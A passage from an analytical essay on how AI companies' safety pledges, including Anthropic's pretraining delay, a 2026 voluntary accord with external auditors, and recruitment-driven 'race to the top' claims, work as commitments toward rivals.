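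The pretraining delay is a weak commitment towards rivals. Anthropic had already begun the delay when Amodei announced it, and it may end in January, so a competitor that plans its training runs months ahead has little time to respond. Rivals also can't easily check that the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. Embedded evaluators could answer the question if they were free to report on training schedules.

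### Six companies and their auditors

When firms pledge jointly, none has to commit first. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on voluntary standards, including independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

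Supporters can point out that the accord asks the same of six companies, so none of them falls behind by complying. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Sceptics say the companies are supervising themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

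In Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's terms, the White House is an intermediary with little power to punish. That may be enough for audits, since a company gives up little by hiring an auditor and will be embarrassed if it misses a public deadline. It probably wouldn't be enough for an agreement to slow down, because the first company to break it could gain a great deal.

The choice of auditor also matters, because one who wants to be hired again may be as poor a guard as the third party in Schelling's house example. Anthropic's own policy addresses this danger by stating that outside reviewers of its risk reports shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, and mustn't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same standard would make the accord's audits more believable to rivals.

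### Recruits, investors and reputation

A pledge can also affect rivals indirectly, by changing where people want to work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission.

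If Amodei is right, a safety practice attracts staff, and rivals copy it to win them back. But he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. He also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He says the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

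The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, agrees with Amodei that a reputation for safety attracts people, but thinks Anthropic has not earned its reputation. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts.

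Investors were not deterred when Anthropic listed its shares the next day, nine months after dropping its pause commitment. The listing raised more than $81 billion, a record. Restraint didn't deter them either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading can't show whether investors valued the caution, expected helpful regulation, or thought the delay would cost very little.

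Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment in February is a better test of whether the commitment itself won staff or customers. If it did, Anthropic should have begun to lose some of them to competitors afterwards, especially those who had chosen it for that reason. If they stayed, they may have been relying on its general reputation, which a company can keep for some time after changing the promises that helped build it.
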